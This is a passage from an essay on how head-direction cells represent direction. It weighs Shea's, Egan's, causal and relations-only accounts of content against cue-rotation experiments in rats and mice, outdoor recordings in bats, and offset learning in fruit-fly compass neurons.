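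The car differs from the ring in that its slot has an irregular shape. That shape shows which part of the slot goes with which part of the track, so a bad start is clearly a mistake. If the track were a perfect circle, the slot would have the same bend all the way along, and the car would get round from any starting position of the pin. Nobody could tell a mistaken start from a different but equally good way of pairing the slot with the track. The ring is like this second car, so Shea's theory has to rely more on the correlation for the ring than for the original car.

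When the lights are on, the correlation alone may even settle which direction the ring represents. Artiga (2026) describes structuralism as the view that representations which exploit a structural correspondence are a distinctive kind, with a mechanism significantly different from a detector's. Shea finds no mechanism of this kind in the dance honeybees use to tell one another where nectar is. Different dances correspond to different directions in an orderly way, but a bee that follows a dance uses only that dance and never compares it with another. Similarly, he says that if the car constantly detected where it was, it would not be exploiting the match between slot and track. So if the sight of the card continually sets the bump, and the legs respond only to the bump's current position, the ring is working as an orderly set of detectors. The structure matters when the rat has to update its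 heading from its own turns.

While the card stays where it is, correlation and success together are enough to pick out the rotation that pairs cell 3 with the direction of the food and to exclude the other seven. It's less clear that they settle which direction each cell represents once the card moves, because "east" and "90° to the right of the card" were the same direction during the rat's training. Shea accepts that the contents of place cells may be indeterminate between absolute locations and locations relative to landmarks when both explain the animal's success equally well.

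Shea offers a rough test for breaking the tie, which is to ask which correlation matters most directly for the task. The rat would miss the food more often if cell 3 lined up less well with the food's direction, but it would do no worse if cell 3 lined up less well only with the card. This favours the food's place in the room, and therefore the verdict that the ring is mistaken. But the test works for cell 3 because a particular reward lies in that direction. If cell 6 affects what the rat does only through the ring's structure, we have to choose between the two descriptions for that cell by extending the result from cell 3. Shea does not regard leftover indeterminacy as a defect, and he expects simple systems to have less precise contents than human thoughts. On this view, there might be no fact about whether some rings are mistaken after the card moves.

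### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan (2026), in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, holds that treating a neural state as a representation does not presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about. On her view, the same state could have had a different content, or none, and we should not look for a relation that gives the ring its content.

Egan distinguishes two kinds of content. Mathematical content belongs to the scientific theory itself. In a model of reaching, for example, one circuit subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target, and it would compute this function wherever we put it. A mariner could use the same subtraction to set a course for buried treasure, if he knew the distance and bearing of both his ship and the treasure from his home port. Egan calls cognitive content, such as "the hand is to the left of the cup", a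 gloss. Researchers add it to show how computing the function helps the animal do what they want to explain.

For a head-direction ring, the mathematical function is roughly

new position = old position + turn (mod 360°)

The ring performs the same addition before and after the card moves. "North", "towards the card" and "towards the food" belong to the gloss, where Egan allows for misrepresentation only relative to a task. After the move, the ring misrepresents the rat's heading if we are explaining how the rat finds food on the east side, but it is correct if we are explaining how the rat keeps its bearings relative to the card. We do not have to decide which description is the true one. When the ring drifts slowly in the dark, however, it adds incorrectly, and Egan thinks that a device can also misrepresent the output of its mathematical function.

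Egan defends the distinction with an imaginary visual mechanism, Visua. On Earth, its states correlate with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism correlate with shadows, which helps the creatures there see. A textbook for readers on both planets could describe the mechanism as representing "edgedows", a category that covers both edges and shadows. Readers would find this accurate but unhelpful, because they want to know how creatures on their own planet see. A textbook on head direction could similarly describe cell 1 as representing "the direction of whatever is currently holding the bump in place". This would be true in every enclosure but would not explain how a particular rat finds its food.

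This argument fits laboratory practice well. An experimenter who moves a card naturally measures headings from it, while someone studying an animal's journeys across open country would measure them from north, and neither has to say the other is wrong about the neurons.

But appealing to a mathematical function doesn't fully solve the original problem. Facchin (2021), in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, objects that mathematical contents fail to meet standard requirements on a theory of content, including determinacy. The ring's equation, for example, holds whatever the offset, so the function doesn't settle which bump position represents the number 0, let alone which represents north. Egan could accept this and say that the ring computes a change of angle, with the zero chosen for convenience. The relations-only view is the same claim applied to directions in the outside world.

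A further difficulty is how we identify the computation. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, points out that if cognitive content helped to determine what a system computes, the computation would be partly a gloss. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that Egan can combine realism about the physical structures with a pragmatic view of their contents. Experimenters can work out the order of the head-direction ring from which cells fire together, without measuring the head, even though they first found the cells by comparing their firing with the head's direction. The ring's order therefore doesn't depend on the gloss, although its zero does. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan adds that scientists want theories that still hold in settings where a particular gloss no longer applies.

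The most direct challenge to Egan is that the rat's own brain constrains the content. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues, from a study of how the brain recognises faces, that content depends on how a system encodes and decodes information, not on what researchers find helpful. This reply is strong where encoding and decoding agree, but they disagree after the card moves. Encoding, from landmark to bump, lines cell 3 up with 90° to the right of the card, while decoding, from bump to legs, treats cell 3 as the direction of the food. Even if the researcher doesn't choose the content, we still don't know whether encoding or decoding settles it.

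It seems too quick, though, to conclude that the choice is only a matter of convenience. We can choose which task to explain, but the task the rat was rewarded for is a fact about its history. A rat trained with fixed food goes hungry after the move, whichever gloss we prefer. Egan can explain this too, since her theory includes facts about the animal's normal surroundings. She and Shea disagree about whether the rat's history of rewards makes one of the contents correct or only gives us a good reason to mention it.

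### When learning resets the ring

On a use-based account, the ring's content can change, but moving the card does not change it at once. Suppose the card stays on the west side and the food on the east. For a few days the rat runs north and finds nothing. Eventually it learns to run forward when cell 5 is at the peak, which now happens when it faces east. Cell 5 now represents the direction of the food, and the ring no longer misrepresents direction.

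If the experimenter then puts the card back on the north side, the bump follows it and the offset returns to 0°. The rat began with this offset, which was correct then but is now an error because of what the rat learned in between. Cell 5 is now at the peak when the rat faces south, so the rat runs south and misses the food.

It's hard to say exactly when the reset happens. One success might be luck, and the rat may go on making the old mistake now and then for days. Learning is gradual, so a theory that ties content to learning probably implies a period in which the content is indeterminate.

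A worse problem arises if the rat uses the ring for more than one thing. Suppose there has always been water on the south side, and the rat has learned to run forward when it is thirsty and cell 5 is at the peak. After the card moves, the rat relearns the way to the food before it next gets thirsty. Cell 5 now leads it east to the food when it is hungry, but also leads it east when it is thirsty, instead of south to the water. The ring then has a new content for finding food, which is correct, while keeping its old content for finding water, which is mistaken. The ring's structure allows one cell to fix the rest only if all the behaviours agree on the offset.

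On the relations-only view, no cell stands for a direction, so moving the card cannot reset which direction a cell stands for. The ring correctly registers every turn the rat makes after its return, so any error must concern the journey. If the rat was facing the card just before the journey and faces it again just after, the bump is in the same place both times, although the rat's heading has changed by 90°. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the ring was supposed to track turns during a ride in a spinning box. As with the food at the wrong wall, comparing the two headings requires something outside the ring that makes them comparable.

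### Where the accounts disagree

On a causal account, what the ring represents depends largely on whether the bump tracks landmarks or directions in the wider world. If the bump always follows a card, a causal theorist has good reason to say that it represents directions relative to the card. If it doesn't follow a card that the animal has reason to distrust, for example when the animal's sense of turning conflicts with what it sees, the card looks more like evidence about something else. The distinction matters less on a use-based account, since a ring that always follows the card can still be wrong about where the food is. Cue rotation experiments bear directly on which of these the bump tracks.

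The accounts also differ over whether the offset matters. On Egan's account and the relations-only view, a ring with a 90° offset computes the same thing as one with a 0° offset. On a use-based account, this holds until the animal has learned to act on the ring, after which only one offset is correct for a given behaviour. On a causal account, the correct offset is the one the landmark normally produces. An inborn offset shared by every animal would need a different explanation from one that each animal acquires through experience.

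The accounts disagree most sharply over the role of behaviour. Suppose an experimenter could shift the bump without moving anything in the room. If the animal then went off course by a matching angle, the offset would help explain how it normally reaches its goal, and a use-based theorist could say that the shifted bump misrepresented the direction. If the animal carried on towards its goal as before, the use-based case that the ring represents particular directions would fail for that task. A causal theorist could still assign the same contents in both cases, and Egan would change only the gloss.

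## Whether the cells follow landmarks or the world

### Rotating and removing the card

The imaginary rat's enclosure is close to a real one. In *Head-direction cells recorded from the postsubiculum in freely moving rats. II*, Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990) used the same cylinder and white card as in their first paper. When they moved the card round the wall, each cell's preferred direction moved by nearly the same angle as the card. Its peak firing rate and tuning-curve width hardly changed.

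Laboratories usually run this test, cue rotation, in three sessions. The experimenter records a cell with the card in its usual place, then takes the rat out, moves the card by about 90° and records again. For the third session, the experimenter returns the card to where it started. In *The stimulus control of local enclosures and barriers over head direction*, Smith, Wood and Dudchenko (2021) carried their rats from the home cage in a covered bucket, by a different route each time, and then once around the arena. This was meant to keep the rats from tracking their own turns between sessions.

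In both pairs of cells that Taube and colleagues recorded together, the two cells always shifted by the same angle. They concluded that changing the surroundings alters only the reference direction, which is also the one thing the ring's structure does not fix.

A causal theorist will take cue rotation as evidence that the cells represent directions relative to the card. A use-based theorist can answer that the test doesn't show whether the rotated ring is right or wrong. The rats were wandering freely around the cylinder, and no reward lay in a fixed direction, so they would have done equally well with any offset. On a use-based account, this task therefore doesn't determine which directions the cells represent.

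Removing the card shifted preferred directions by at least 24° in 8 of 13 cells, but all the cells kept firing at the same peak rates and over equally wide ranges of directions. This is harder to reconcile with the simplest causal account, because a cell that only signaled the card's direction should have lost its tuning when the card disappeared. In the other five cells the shift was smaller than 24°, so something else was probably holding the ring roughly in place, such as smells on the floor or the rat's sense of its own turning.

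The shape of the enclosure also affects the cells' preferred directions. When Taube and colleagues replaced the cylinder with a rectangular box, 8 of 10 cells shifted by at least 48°, and in a square box 3 of 8 did. Later work that Smith and colleagues review suggests that shape controls the cells mainly in disoriented rats, which have few other cues. These results fit Egan's deliberately unspecific description of the content, "the direction of whatever is currently holding the bump in place". A causal theorist who wants a more specific description has to explain why the card should count as the normal cause and the walls as a substitute.

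### Familiar, new and unreliable landmarks

A landmark has to be familiar before it can set the ring's direction. According to *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, a 2024 review, when a rat enters an environment, a cue card sets the cells' preferred directions only if the rat has already learned how the card lines up with them. *Preferential use of the landmark navigational system by head direction cells in rats* (Goodridge and Taube, 1995) found that an established landmark usually prevails over the rat's sense of how far it has turned.

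Knierim, Kudrimoti and McNaughton (1995), in *Place cells, head direction cells, and the learning of landmark stability*, tested whether a rat's experience could weaken a landmark's control over the cells. They trained two groups of rats in a cylinder with a single card, and disoriented only one group before each session. For those rats, the card appeared at a different angle to their internal sense of direction each time. The experimenters then disoriented all the rats before recording. The card had much weaker control over the cells of the rats that had also been disoriented before training.

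Skaggs and colleagues concluded that vision influences head-direction cells but does not fully determine what they do. The result favours the idea that the ring uses the card as evidence about some steadier direction, and so counts against any theory on which seeing the card is enough to fix what the ring represents. But a causal theorist can reasonably reply that, in the model Skaggs and colleagues built, such a card hardly pulls the bump at all. For these rats, then, the card never became a regular cause of any particular bump position, so a causal theory would not predict that the cells represent its direction.

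A rat can check the card only against other cues and its record of its own turns, not against the room itself. The training disrupted the relation between the card and the rat's own sense of direction, so a card fixed firmly to the wall would have seemed just as unreliable. We therefore also can't conclude that the cells of these rats follow the room instead.

Lozano Navarro (2015), in *Landmark Processing by Head Direction Cells*, recorded from rats in a square enclosure with several familiar cues, then changed the arrangement. The cells' preferred directions followed the cues that had moved rather than those that had stayed in place. If the ring's task is to stay lined up with the room, this was an error. A defender of that view can explain the error by saying that an animal without an independent sense of direction can't know which cues have moved, since it sees only that the arrangement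 is different. But in that case the cells track the room only as well as their landmarks do.

Landmarks must also be distinguishable. In another experiment, Lozano Navarro placed two cards on opposite sides of an arena and rotated them together. Preferred directions followed the pair reliably when the cards differed in contrast or in the orientation of a bar, and less strongly when the bar differed only in height or sideways position. To a rat that can't tell the two cards apart, two orientations 180° apart look the same, just as four do in an empty square room. *Retrosplenial and postsubicular head direction cells compared during visual landmark discrimination* (Lozano, Page and colleagues, 2017) compares two brain regions that receive visual input, using the same kind of arena.

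### Connected rooms

In the experiments described so far, only the landmark gave the enclosure a direction. Smith and colleagues tested whether the cells follow the walls around the rat or the wider maze. Five rats explored four identical compartments, each about 40 cm by 36 cm, that opened off a shared corridor. In one version, all four compartments faced the same way. In the other, the corridor bent and each compartment faced 60° away from its neighbour, so cells that followed the compartment's own walls should shift their preferred directions by 60° from one compartment to the next.

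The 54 head-direction cells kept roughly the same preferred directions in all the compartments. But walls can set the direction the ring represents. In a second experiment, in an octagonal arena with only one cue to distinguish its sides, rotating a barrier by 90° affected 30 head-direction cells about as much as rotating a card.

The difference probably depends on how the rat arrives. When a rat walks from one compartment to another, its bump persists and turning signals update it. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier study by Yoder and colleagues in which this updating worked over longer distances. Preferred directions stayed generally stable between the start and the goal of a maze with 14 T-shaped choice points, with small shifts along the way. They also stayed largely stable when rats ran from a familiar square enclosure into an unfamiliar circular one in the next room.

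These results favour a reference wider than the nearest walls, and a use-based theorist can point to an advantage in having one. Rats can tell identical compartments apart when the compartments face different ways, but have difficulty when they are parallel. A steady compass would explain the difference, because the rat could notice that the compartment was turned. But the relations-only view can explain the recordings just as well. The ring added up the turns between compartments correctly, which it could do without representing north or any other particular direction.

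### The whole ring during a cue shift

Researchers who record only a few cells can see where the ring ends up after a landmark moves, but little of how it gets there. Ajabi and colleagues tracked this movement in three mice, using the thalamus recordings and circular screen described earlier. After a baseline period, each session had four rounds, each with two minutes of darkness and then two minutes with the stripe shifted by a further 90°.

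When the bump moved to match the stripe's new position, it passed through all the angles in between, and no second bump appeared. This is how a ring attractor should behave, and it extends the evidence from pairs of cells to more than a hundred cells at once. Some of these resets were quick and others took more than 30 seconds, which suggests that other cues delayed the bump's movement.

The position of the bump did not fully describe what the cells were doing. Ajabi and colleagues therefore measured a second quantity, which they call network gain. Each cell's tuning curve predicts how active it should be at the direction the population currently indicates. Network gain is the single number that, multiplied by all these predictions, comes closest to the activity actually recorded:

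gain = Σ rᵢ fᵢ(θ) / Σ fᵢ(θ)²

Here θ is the direction decoded from the population, fᵢ(θ) is the activity that cell i's tuning curve predicts at that direction, and rᵢ is the cell's recorded activity. The sums run over all the cells. If every cell is 30% less active than predicted, the gain is 0.7. The researchers then divided the gain by its average for the baseline period, so that 1 means normal activity.

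Gain fell soon after the stripe reappeared, and it fell further in fast resets than in slow ones. To compare resets of similar size, the researchers looked at 42 between 70° and 110°, 22 fast and 20 slow. A ring attractor model with gain added correctly classified these as fast or slow 71% of the time. A weaker bump of activity seems easier to move. The researchers hypothesize that low gain reflects uncertainty about direction.

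In the dark, gain also depended on where the bump was. It stayed close to normal while the bump was near the position it had held when the animal faced the stripe, and dropped more when the bump moved away. The researchers call this a memory trace of the stripe.

The trace bears on the earlier wider-structure reply because it marks one position on an otherwise even ring, and this mark corresponds to something outside the ring. Someone who knew what the mark meant could work out which bump position went with the stripe. But the stripe left the mark, so the mark records an anchor and can't replace one. Ajabi and colleagues leave open whether the trace affects how the mouse navigates.

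### The pull of the old orientation

Moving the stripe did not erase the earlier pairing. In the first dark period, before any shift, the bump drifted without favouring either direction. After the first 90° shift, when the stripe was turned off, the bump tended to drift back towards its original offset. By the fourth dark period the stripe had moved 270° in all, so the shorter way back was another 90° in the same direction, and the bump drifted that way.

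Ajabi and colleagues then showed the shifted stripe for only 20 seconds at a time, alternating between 90° to one side of its original place and 90° to the other. The bump still followed the stripe, but when the screen went dark it returned towards its original offset much more strongly than after a two-minute showing. Gain in the dark had extra peaks at the positions corresponding to the shifted stripe, so traces of more than one pairing seem to have coexisted. In their model, longer exposure gives the cells time to form new associations with the parts of the surroundings that have not moved.

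This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ring's content follows its current offset. In the dark, the ring has only turning signals to go on, so it should drift away from its new offset equally often in both directions. Something stored from the baseline period must be pulling it back. Anyone who argues that the ring temporarily misrepresented direction can therefore point to an earlier pairing that still affected it.

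However, the pull toward the old pairing does not by itself make that pairing correct. A pendulum also returns to its lowest point, but its other positions are not errors. Like the rats in the cylinder, these mice were exploring with no reward in a fixed direction, so a use-based theorist cannot appeal to success. A causal theorist is in a slightly better position and can say that content depends on the causes that shaped the stored associations. On that view, 20 seconds is too short to change the content and two minutes begins to change it, with no sharp boundary between them.

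In the last of the mouse experiments, the researchers rotated the stripe continuously for seven minutes, at 1.5° or 3° a second, while the mouse moved about freely. The bump followed the stripe in every session. At the faster speed, if a mouse had kept its head still for ten seconds, its bump would have moved by 30°. That movement is correct relative to the stripe, because the angle between head and stripe has changed by 30°. But under any account of what the ring represents, it should count as an error relative to the room, because the head has not turned.

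When the stripe disappeared, the bump kept rotating in the same direction at a similar speed, and began to settle only as it approached its original offset. Ajabi and colleagues suggest that the long conflict had changed how strongly signals for turning in each direction moved the bump. With no stripe to follow, the ring now registered turns that the mouse had not made. This is a mistake under both the relations-only view and Egan's theory, as is ordinary drift in the dark, and neither requires settling which bump position stands for north.

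### Two copies of the same landmark

If an experimenter puts a second copy of a familiar card on another wall, a cell that simply responds to the direction of the card should then have two preferred directions. LaChance, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Landmark-modulated directional coding in postrhinal cortex*, found such cells in the rat's postrhinal cortex, an area that may help to tie the sense of direction to visual landmarks. Classic head-direction cells have a single preferred direction, as we would expect of a network that can hold only one bump.

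The postrhinal cells are the best case so far for cells that represent direction relative to a landmark, and they also follow the landmark when it moves. The 2025 study *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* rotated the visual cue by 90° and recorded 68 of these cells for anticlockwise shifts and 66 for clockwise ones. The average change in the cells' preferred direction was statistically indistinguishable from the cue's rotation, although the rats' behaviour did not change.

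But these cells don't show what the ring represents. *Distinct codes for environment structure and symmetry in postrhinal and retrosplenial cortices* (2024) reports that their tuning depends on the animal's own view of the landmark. Cells that prefer the landmark's direction tend to have a sharp peak in their tuning curves, while cells that prefer the opposite direction have a sharp trough where the landmark is. These cells are also more broadly tuned than head-direction cells elsewhere. Jeffrey Taube, senior author on the duplication study, says in Dartmouth's *Landmark-Tracking Neuron Helps Rats Know Where They Are* that they behave very differently from all the other head-direction cells studied in the past 35 years.

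Lachance (2022), in *Spatial Representation in Postrhinal Cortex*, temporarily silenced the anterior thalamus with a drug and found that the postrhinal signal depends partly on the classic head-direction signal. These postrhinal cells most likely combine a sense of direction with the sight of particular landmarks. A causal theorist could then say that they represent landmark directions, while the ring represents something less tied to any one landmark.

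Cells in the retrosplenial cortex, which passes information about the surroundings to the head-direction system, show a similar division. In *Landmark-Based Updating of the Head Direction System by Retrosplenial Cortex*, Page and Jeffery (2018) describe cells that follow local cues over the overall head-direction signal, so their preferred directions are reversed between two compartments that face opposite ways. *Environment Symmetry Drives a Multidirectional Code in Rat Retrosplenial Cortex* (2022) reports that in enclosures that look the same after a half turn or after each quarter turn, some retrosplenial cells developed several preferred directions matching the enclosure's symmetry. These cells therefore respond the same way to directions that look alike, while the ring can represent only one of those directions at a time.

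A second preferred direction doesn't always come from a landmark. In *Intrinsic Bipolar Head‐Direction Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded 1,282 neurons in six rats and found 106 with two stable preferred directions, usually about 90° or 180° apart. The walls of the square enclosure don't seem to explain this, because the two peaks stayed in place in a circular enclosure and in complete darkness. When the experimenters rotated the visual cue, both peaks moved with it, as did the preferred directions of ordinary head-direction cells recorded at the same time. By contrast, in the cells that Kornienko and colleagues recorded in the same part of the brain, the strength of the second direction often depended on which pattern of lights was showing.

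Two peaks show that a cell represents two landmarks only if duplicating the landmark produces the second peak. LaChance and colleagues showed that it does in the postrhinal cells.

### Bats on an island

A laboratory enclosure is so small that "towards the north wall" and "north" are almost always the same direction unless someone moves the walls. Palgi, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Head-direction cells as a neural compass in bats navigating outdoors*, recorded head-direction cells over a much larger area. They caught six wild Egyptian fruit bats in Tanzania, implanted electrodes and took the bats to Latham Island, which is uninhabited and about 350 m by 250 m. They released the bats one at a time at night, each carrying a device that logged its neural activity and GPS position. Of the 406 neurons they could analyse, 97 were head-direction cells.

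Because of cliffs, boulders and tents, a bat could see only part of the island at any moment. Its cells might therefore have used different landmarks in different places, so that each cell's preferred direction varied across the island. The researchers call this the mosaic hypothesis. The alternative was a global compass, in which each cell keeps the same preferred direction over the whole island.

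The results strongly favoured the global compass. The west and south shores lie at about 90° to each other, so the tuning of a cell anchored to the nearest shoreline should have shifted by about 90° between them. The median difference was under 30°. The researchers also divided the island into overlapping squares, 40 m on a side, and compared each cell's tuning inside a square with its tuning everywhere else. The median correlation across the population was about 0.75. They also searched for cells that were sharply tuned in each place but to different directions, and found no convincing examples.

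Preferred directions also stayed stable when bats flew over parts of the island they had never visited. Two bats flew out over the sea, one reaching 282 m from the shore, and the few head-direction cells recorded on those flights stayed stable too.

A single boulder can't be the reference, because preferred directions would have turned as the bat flew round it. The Moon would be a better reference, since it is so far away that its direction hardly changes across the island, but it moves during the night. Palgi and colleagues compared 20 cells with and without the Moon in view. For half the cells, the Moon was out of view because it was below the horizon, and for the other half, clouds hid both the Moon and the stars. Preferred directions stayed much the same in both groups.

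The Earth's magnetic field does not explain the result either. Palgi and colleagues recorded some of the neurons inside a flight tent on the island, and the preferred directions rotated between the tent and the open air, although the magnetic field is the same in both. A separate experiment that manipulated the field in a laboratory tunnel also counted against this explanation. The researchers conclude by elimination that the bats learned the arrangement of many local landmarks and worked out their direction from the whole arrangement.

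On the island, the cells follow something much wider than a card. This suits a use-based theory, because one steady compass is far more useful than a patchwork of local ones to an animal navigating between distant feeding places. But the recordings don't test whether the bats relied on it to do so. A causal theorist can also treat the whole island as the landmark and say that the cells represent directions relative to its layout. Experimenters can't rotate the island, so outdoors these directions always match directions relative to north.

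The cell's preferred direction inside the tent differed from its preferred direction outside, so if it stood for north in both places, it would have to be wrong in at least one. It is simpler to suppose that each familiar setting has its own pairing of bump positions with directions. This account suits the causal theorist, and Egan can accept it as two glosses on one mechanism. A use-based theorist can accept it too, provided the animal learns to act on each pairing separately.

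The compass took time to stabilise. On the first nights, some cells' preferred directions shifted considerably between the first five minutes of a session and the next five, in one case by 123°. On later nights such shifts were small. The researchers had to compare different cells because they could not follow the same neurons from night to night, but changes in the bats' flight behaviour or in recording quality did not explain the trend. For five of the six bats, the Moon and stars were visible on the first night outdoors. Palgi and colleagues suggest that the bats may have needed the sky to anchor the compass at first, but not once they had learned the landmarks.

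Whether those early shifts were errors depends on what fixes the direction the ring represents. If landmarks or successful flights must first establish what each bump position stands for, that pairing may not have been settled on the first night, and the shifts may not have been errors. On the relations-only view, no such pairing is needed, so a bump that moves by 123° without a matching turn of the head is an error even when the island is new to the bat.

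## How flies learn the offset between ring and scene

Palgi and colleagues recorded different cells on different nights, so they could only infer that the bats' compass was settling. In fruit flies, researchers can watch the whole ring while the animal gets used to a new scene, and can interfere with what it learns.

### From the eye to the ring

The fly's head-direction cells, called compass neurons, each occupy one wedge of the ring-shaped ellipsoid body. The experiments below held the fly's head still, so they don't distinguish head direction from body direction.

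Visual information reaches the compass neurons through a second group of cells, called ring neurons after the shape of their axons. A ring neuron responds to features in one part of the visual field, such as a stripe on the left. Its axon circles the ellipsoid body and overlaps every compass neuron. Ring neurons are inhibitory, so a stripe holds the bump in place by suppressing the other positions on the ring.

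If these connections were all equally strong, a stripe would inhibit the whole ring evenly, and the ring would lose the information about where the stripe was. Fisher, Lu and colleagues, in *Sensorimotor experience remaps visual input to a heading-direction network*, tested this by recording from 73 compass neurons in 68 flies while a bright vertical stripe flashed at random positions. Almost every neuron was inhibited by the stripe at some positions and unaffected by it at others. In two flies they recorded a pair of adjacent neurons, and the two neurons in each pair had similar preferences. Across flies, however, a neuron's place on the ring did not predict which stripe positions inhibited it, at least among the 21 neurons whose place they knew, so these recordings show no sign of an inborn offset that all flies share.

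This fits the earlier finding that each fly has its own offset. Once a fly has an offset, the scene keeps the bump at that offset. Seelig and Jayaraman made their stripe jump by 60° or 120° while the fly was walking. Over 50 jumps in six flies, the bump generally followed the stripe and restored that fly's offset, though sometimes slowly.

The offset also depends on the scene. In *Generation of stable heading representations in diverse visual scenes*, Kim, Hermundstad and colleagues (2019) showed ten flies two scenes made from photographs, a forest and an open space. When the scene changed, the offset shifted by an amount that seemed to vary randomly between flies. When the first scene came back, its old offset usually did too.

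### The learning rule

Kim and colleagues explain these results with a rule for changing the connections between ring neurons and compass neurons. It resembles the rule Skaggs and colleagues proposed for rats, but the signs are reversed because the visual input is inhibitory.

1. The fly arrives in a new scene. Inhibition from the ring neurons is random, so no view consistently favours any position. The ring attractor still maintains a single bump, at an arbitrary position.
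2. The view activates some of the ring neurons. Their inhibition of the compass neurons in the bump weakens, and their inhibition of the quiet compass neurons strengthens.
3. The fly turns. Turning signals move the bump, the view shifts by the same angle, and the rule pairs the new view with the new position.
4. After enough turns, each view inhibits every position except the one that the turning signals have usually reached when the fly had that view. If the turning signals later make a mistake, vision can correct it.

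Step 2 has two versions. In most of Kim and colleagues' simulations, inhibition strengthens when a compass neuron is active and the ring neuron is silent. A new scene can then erase what the fly learned about features it no longer sees. In the version given above, only the connections of active ring neurons change, so the pairing for one scene can survive while the fly is somewhere else. Later evidence favours this version. In a 2025 preprint, *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity*, Plitt, Turner-Evans and colleagues found that most flies went back to their old offset after six minutes in the dark.

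A ring with four compass neurons is enough to show how the rule works. The neurons A, B, C and D sit at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The scene has a single stripe, and there is one ring neuron for each place the stripe can be: ahead, left, behind or right. Each connection from a ring neuron to a compass neuron has an inhibition strength between 0 and 10. Whenever the fly pauses at a heading, the active ring neuron's inhibition drops by 1 on the compass neuron that has the bump and rises by 1 on the other three, within those limits.

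Suppose a fly enters the scene facing the stripe, with its bump at B. It makes five full turns to the right, pausing every 90°. After the first quarter turn the stripe is on its left and the bump is at C, so the rule pairs "left" with C. A second fly has the same random connections and makes the same turns, but its bump starts at D. The table gives the inhibition on A, B, C and D, in that order. At first the differences in inhibition are too small to move the bump, so only the turning signals move it.

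| Where the stripe is | Before learning | After learning, bump started at B | After learning, bump started at D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ahead | 4, 5, 6, 5 | 9, 0, 10, 10 | 9, 10, 10, 0 |
| left | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 10, 10, 0, 9 | 1, 10, 10, 9 |
| behind | 5, 4, 5, 6 | 10, 9, 10, 1 | 10, 0, 10, 10 |
| right | 5, 6, 4, 5 | 0, 10, 9, 10 | 10, 10, 0, 10 |

Each view now leaves one position almost free of inhibition. If the first fly's bump has slipped to C when the fly faces the stripe, the inhibition is 10 at C and 0 at B, so the bump moves back to B. In the second fly, the same view would move the bump to D. If we count facing the stripe as 0°, the first fly's offset is 90° and the second fly's is 270°.

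In both flies, the position that a view leaves free is

free position = offset − bearing of the stripe (mod 360°)

where the bearing is measured clockwise from straight ahead. With the stripe on the right, for example, the first fly's free position is 90° − 90° = 0°, which is A.

The rule works equally well for any offset because it depends only on which cells are active together and applies to all the compass neurons in the same way. If we shifted the starting connections and the starting bump by one place, the same turns would produce the same table with its columns shifted by one place. The rule removes disagreement between the view and the turning signals, and none is left at an offset of 90° or 270°. The simulations of Kim and colleagues, which began with random connections and a random pattern of activity, also settled on a stable but random offset.

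### Giving a fly a new offset

If the offset is learned in this way, an experimenter should be able to teach a fly a different one. Kim and colleagues did so with optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons genetically altered to respond to it. The fly was fixed in place but beating its wings, and a screen around it showed the scene. Shining a laser on one part of the ellipsoid body created a bump there, and the fly's own bump disappeared.

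The experimenters moved the artificial bump through eight positions, 45° apart, spending about two seconds at each. They turned the scene in step with it, keeping the angle between the two at 90°. After five minutes they switched the stimulation off and let the fly steer the scene with its wingbeats again. The bump kept the 90° offset. Later in the session, they used the same method to train an offset of −90°.

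On average, the offset shifted by about the full amount the experimenters imposed. The average difference between the imposed and actual shifts was statistically indistinguishable from zero both in 25 trials with a stripe, from 14 flies, and in 19 trials with a natural scene, from ten flies. The offset did not reliably follow the imposed one in flies that lacked the light-sensitive protein, or when the experimenters moved the bump in darkness, so the change required both moving the bump and showing the scene. The tests after each pairing took only a few minutes, and the experiment doesn't show how much longer the new offset would have lasted.

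A fly can learn a new offset from pairings over only part of the ring. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues chose an offset 180° from the fly's own but paired the bump with the stripe over only half of the ring. In 6 of 10 flies, the new offset spread to the whole ring. When the pairing covered only 60°, this happened in 7 of 20 flies. All four flies that began the test with both the bump and the stripe inside the trained range switched, compared with 3 of the other 16. The offset probably spreads because turning signals carry the bump out of the trained range with its new offset intact, and the learning rule then extends that offset to the rest of the ring. The fly's circuit therefore comes close to the mathematical case, in which one pairing fixes all the others.

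The experimenters also trained the ring on a mirror image of the scene. For ten minutes, in eight flies, they reversed the normal relation between the bump's movement and the scene's. Afterwards, vision could drive the bump backwards as the fly turned. In their model, turning signals eventually corrected this, but the tests on real flies were too short to show whether the same happens in them. The model did not correct a rotated offset, which became more stable with further experience. A fly therefore has an internal check on whether its ring runs the right way round, but no comparable check on its offset.

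Plitt and colleagues repeated the pairing experiment and traced the learning to a third group of cells, which release the chemical octopamine. These cells have their own bump, which moves with the compass bump, and they send most of their output to the nearby axons of ring neurons. The researchers taught each fly two offsets, 0° and 180°, in random order. When they silenced the octopamine cells during the pairing, the offset afterwards was on average about 90° from the one they had tried to teach. We would expect this if the flies had learned nothing, because any fixed offset is on average 90° from 0° and 180°.

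In the reverse experiment, they activated the octopamine cells at a chosen position, showed the fly a stripe and silenced the compass neurons at that position. The fly still learned the new offset, so the learning doesn't require activity in the compass neurons, even though that activity normally drives the octopamine cells.

### Scenes that look the same from two directions

So far, each view of the scene has matched only one heading, but a scene with two identical stripes on opposite sides looks the same after half a turn. In the four-neuron example, suppose a fly with the original random connections starts out facing one stripe, with its bump at B. After half a turn, it faces the other stripe and its bump is at D. Each time the fly faces a stripe, the rule lowers the inhibition where the bump is and raises it elsewhere. Over a full turn, the changes at B and D cancel, while inhibition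 at A and C rises both times. After five full turns, the ring neuron for a stripe straight ahead inhibits A, B, C and D with strengths of 10, 5, 10 and 5, so this view now supports B and D equally.

The ring attractor allows only one bump, so it can hold only one offset at a time. Seelig and Jayaraman showed seven flies a scene of this kind. There was always a single bump, which usually kept the same offset but in a few cases jumped to a different one.

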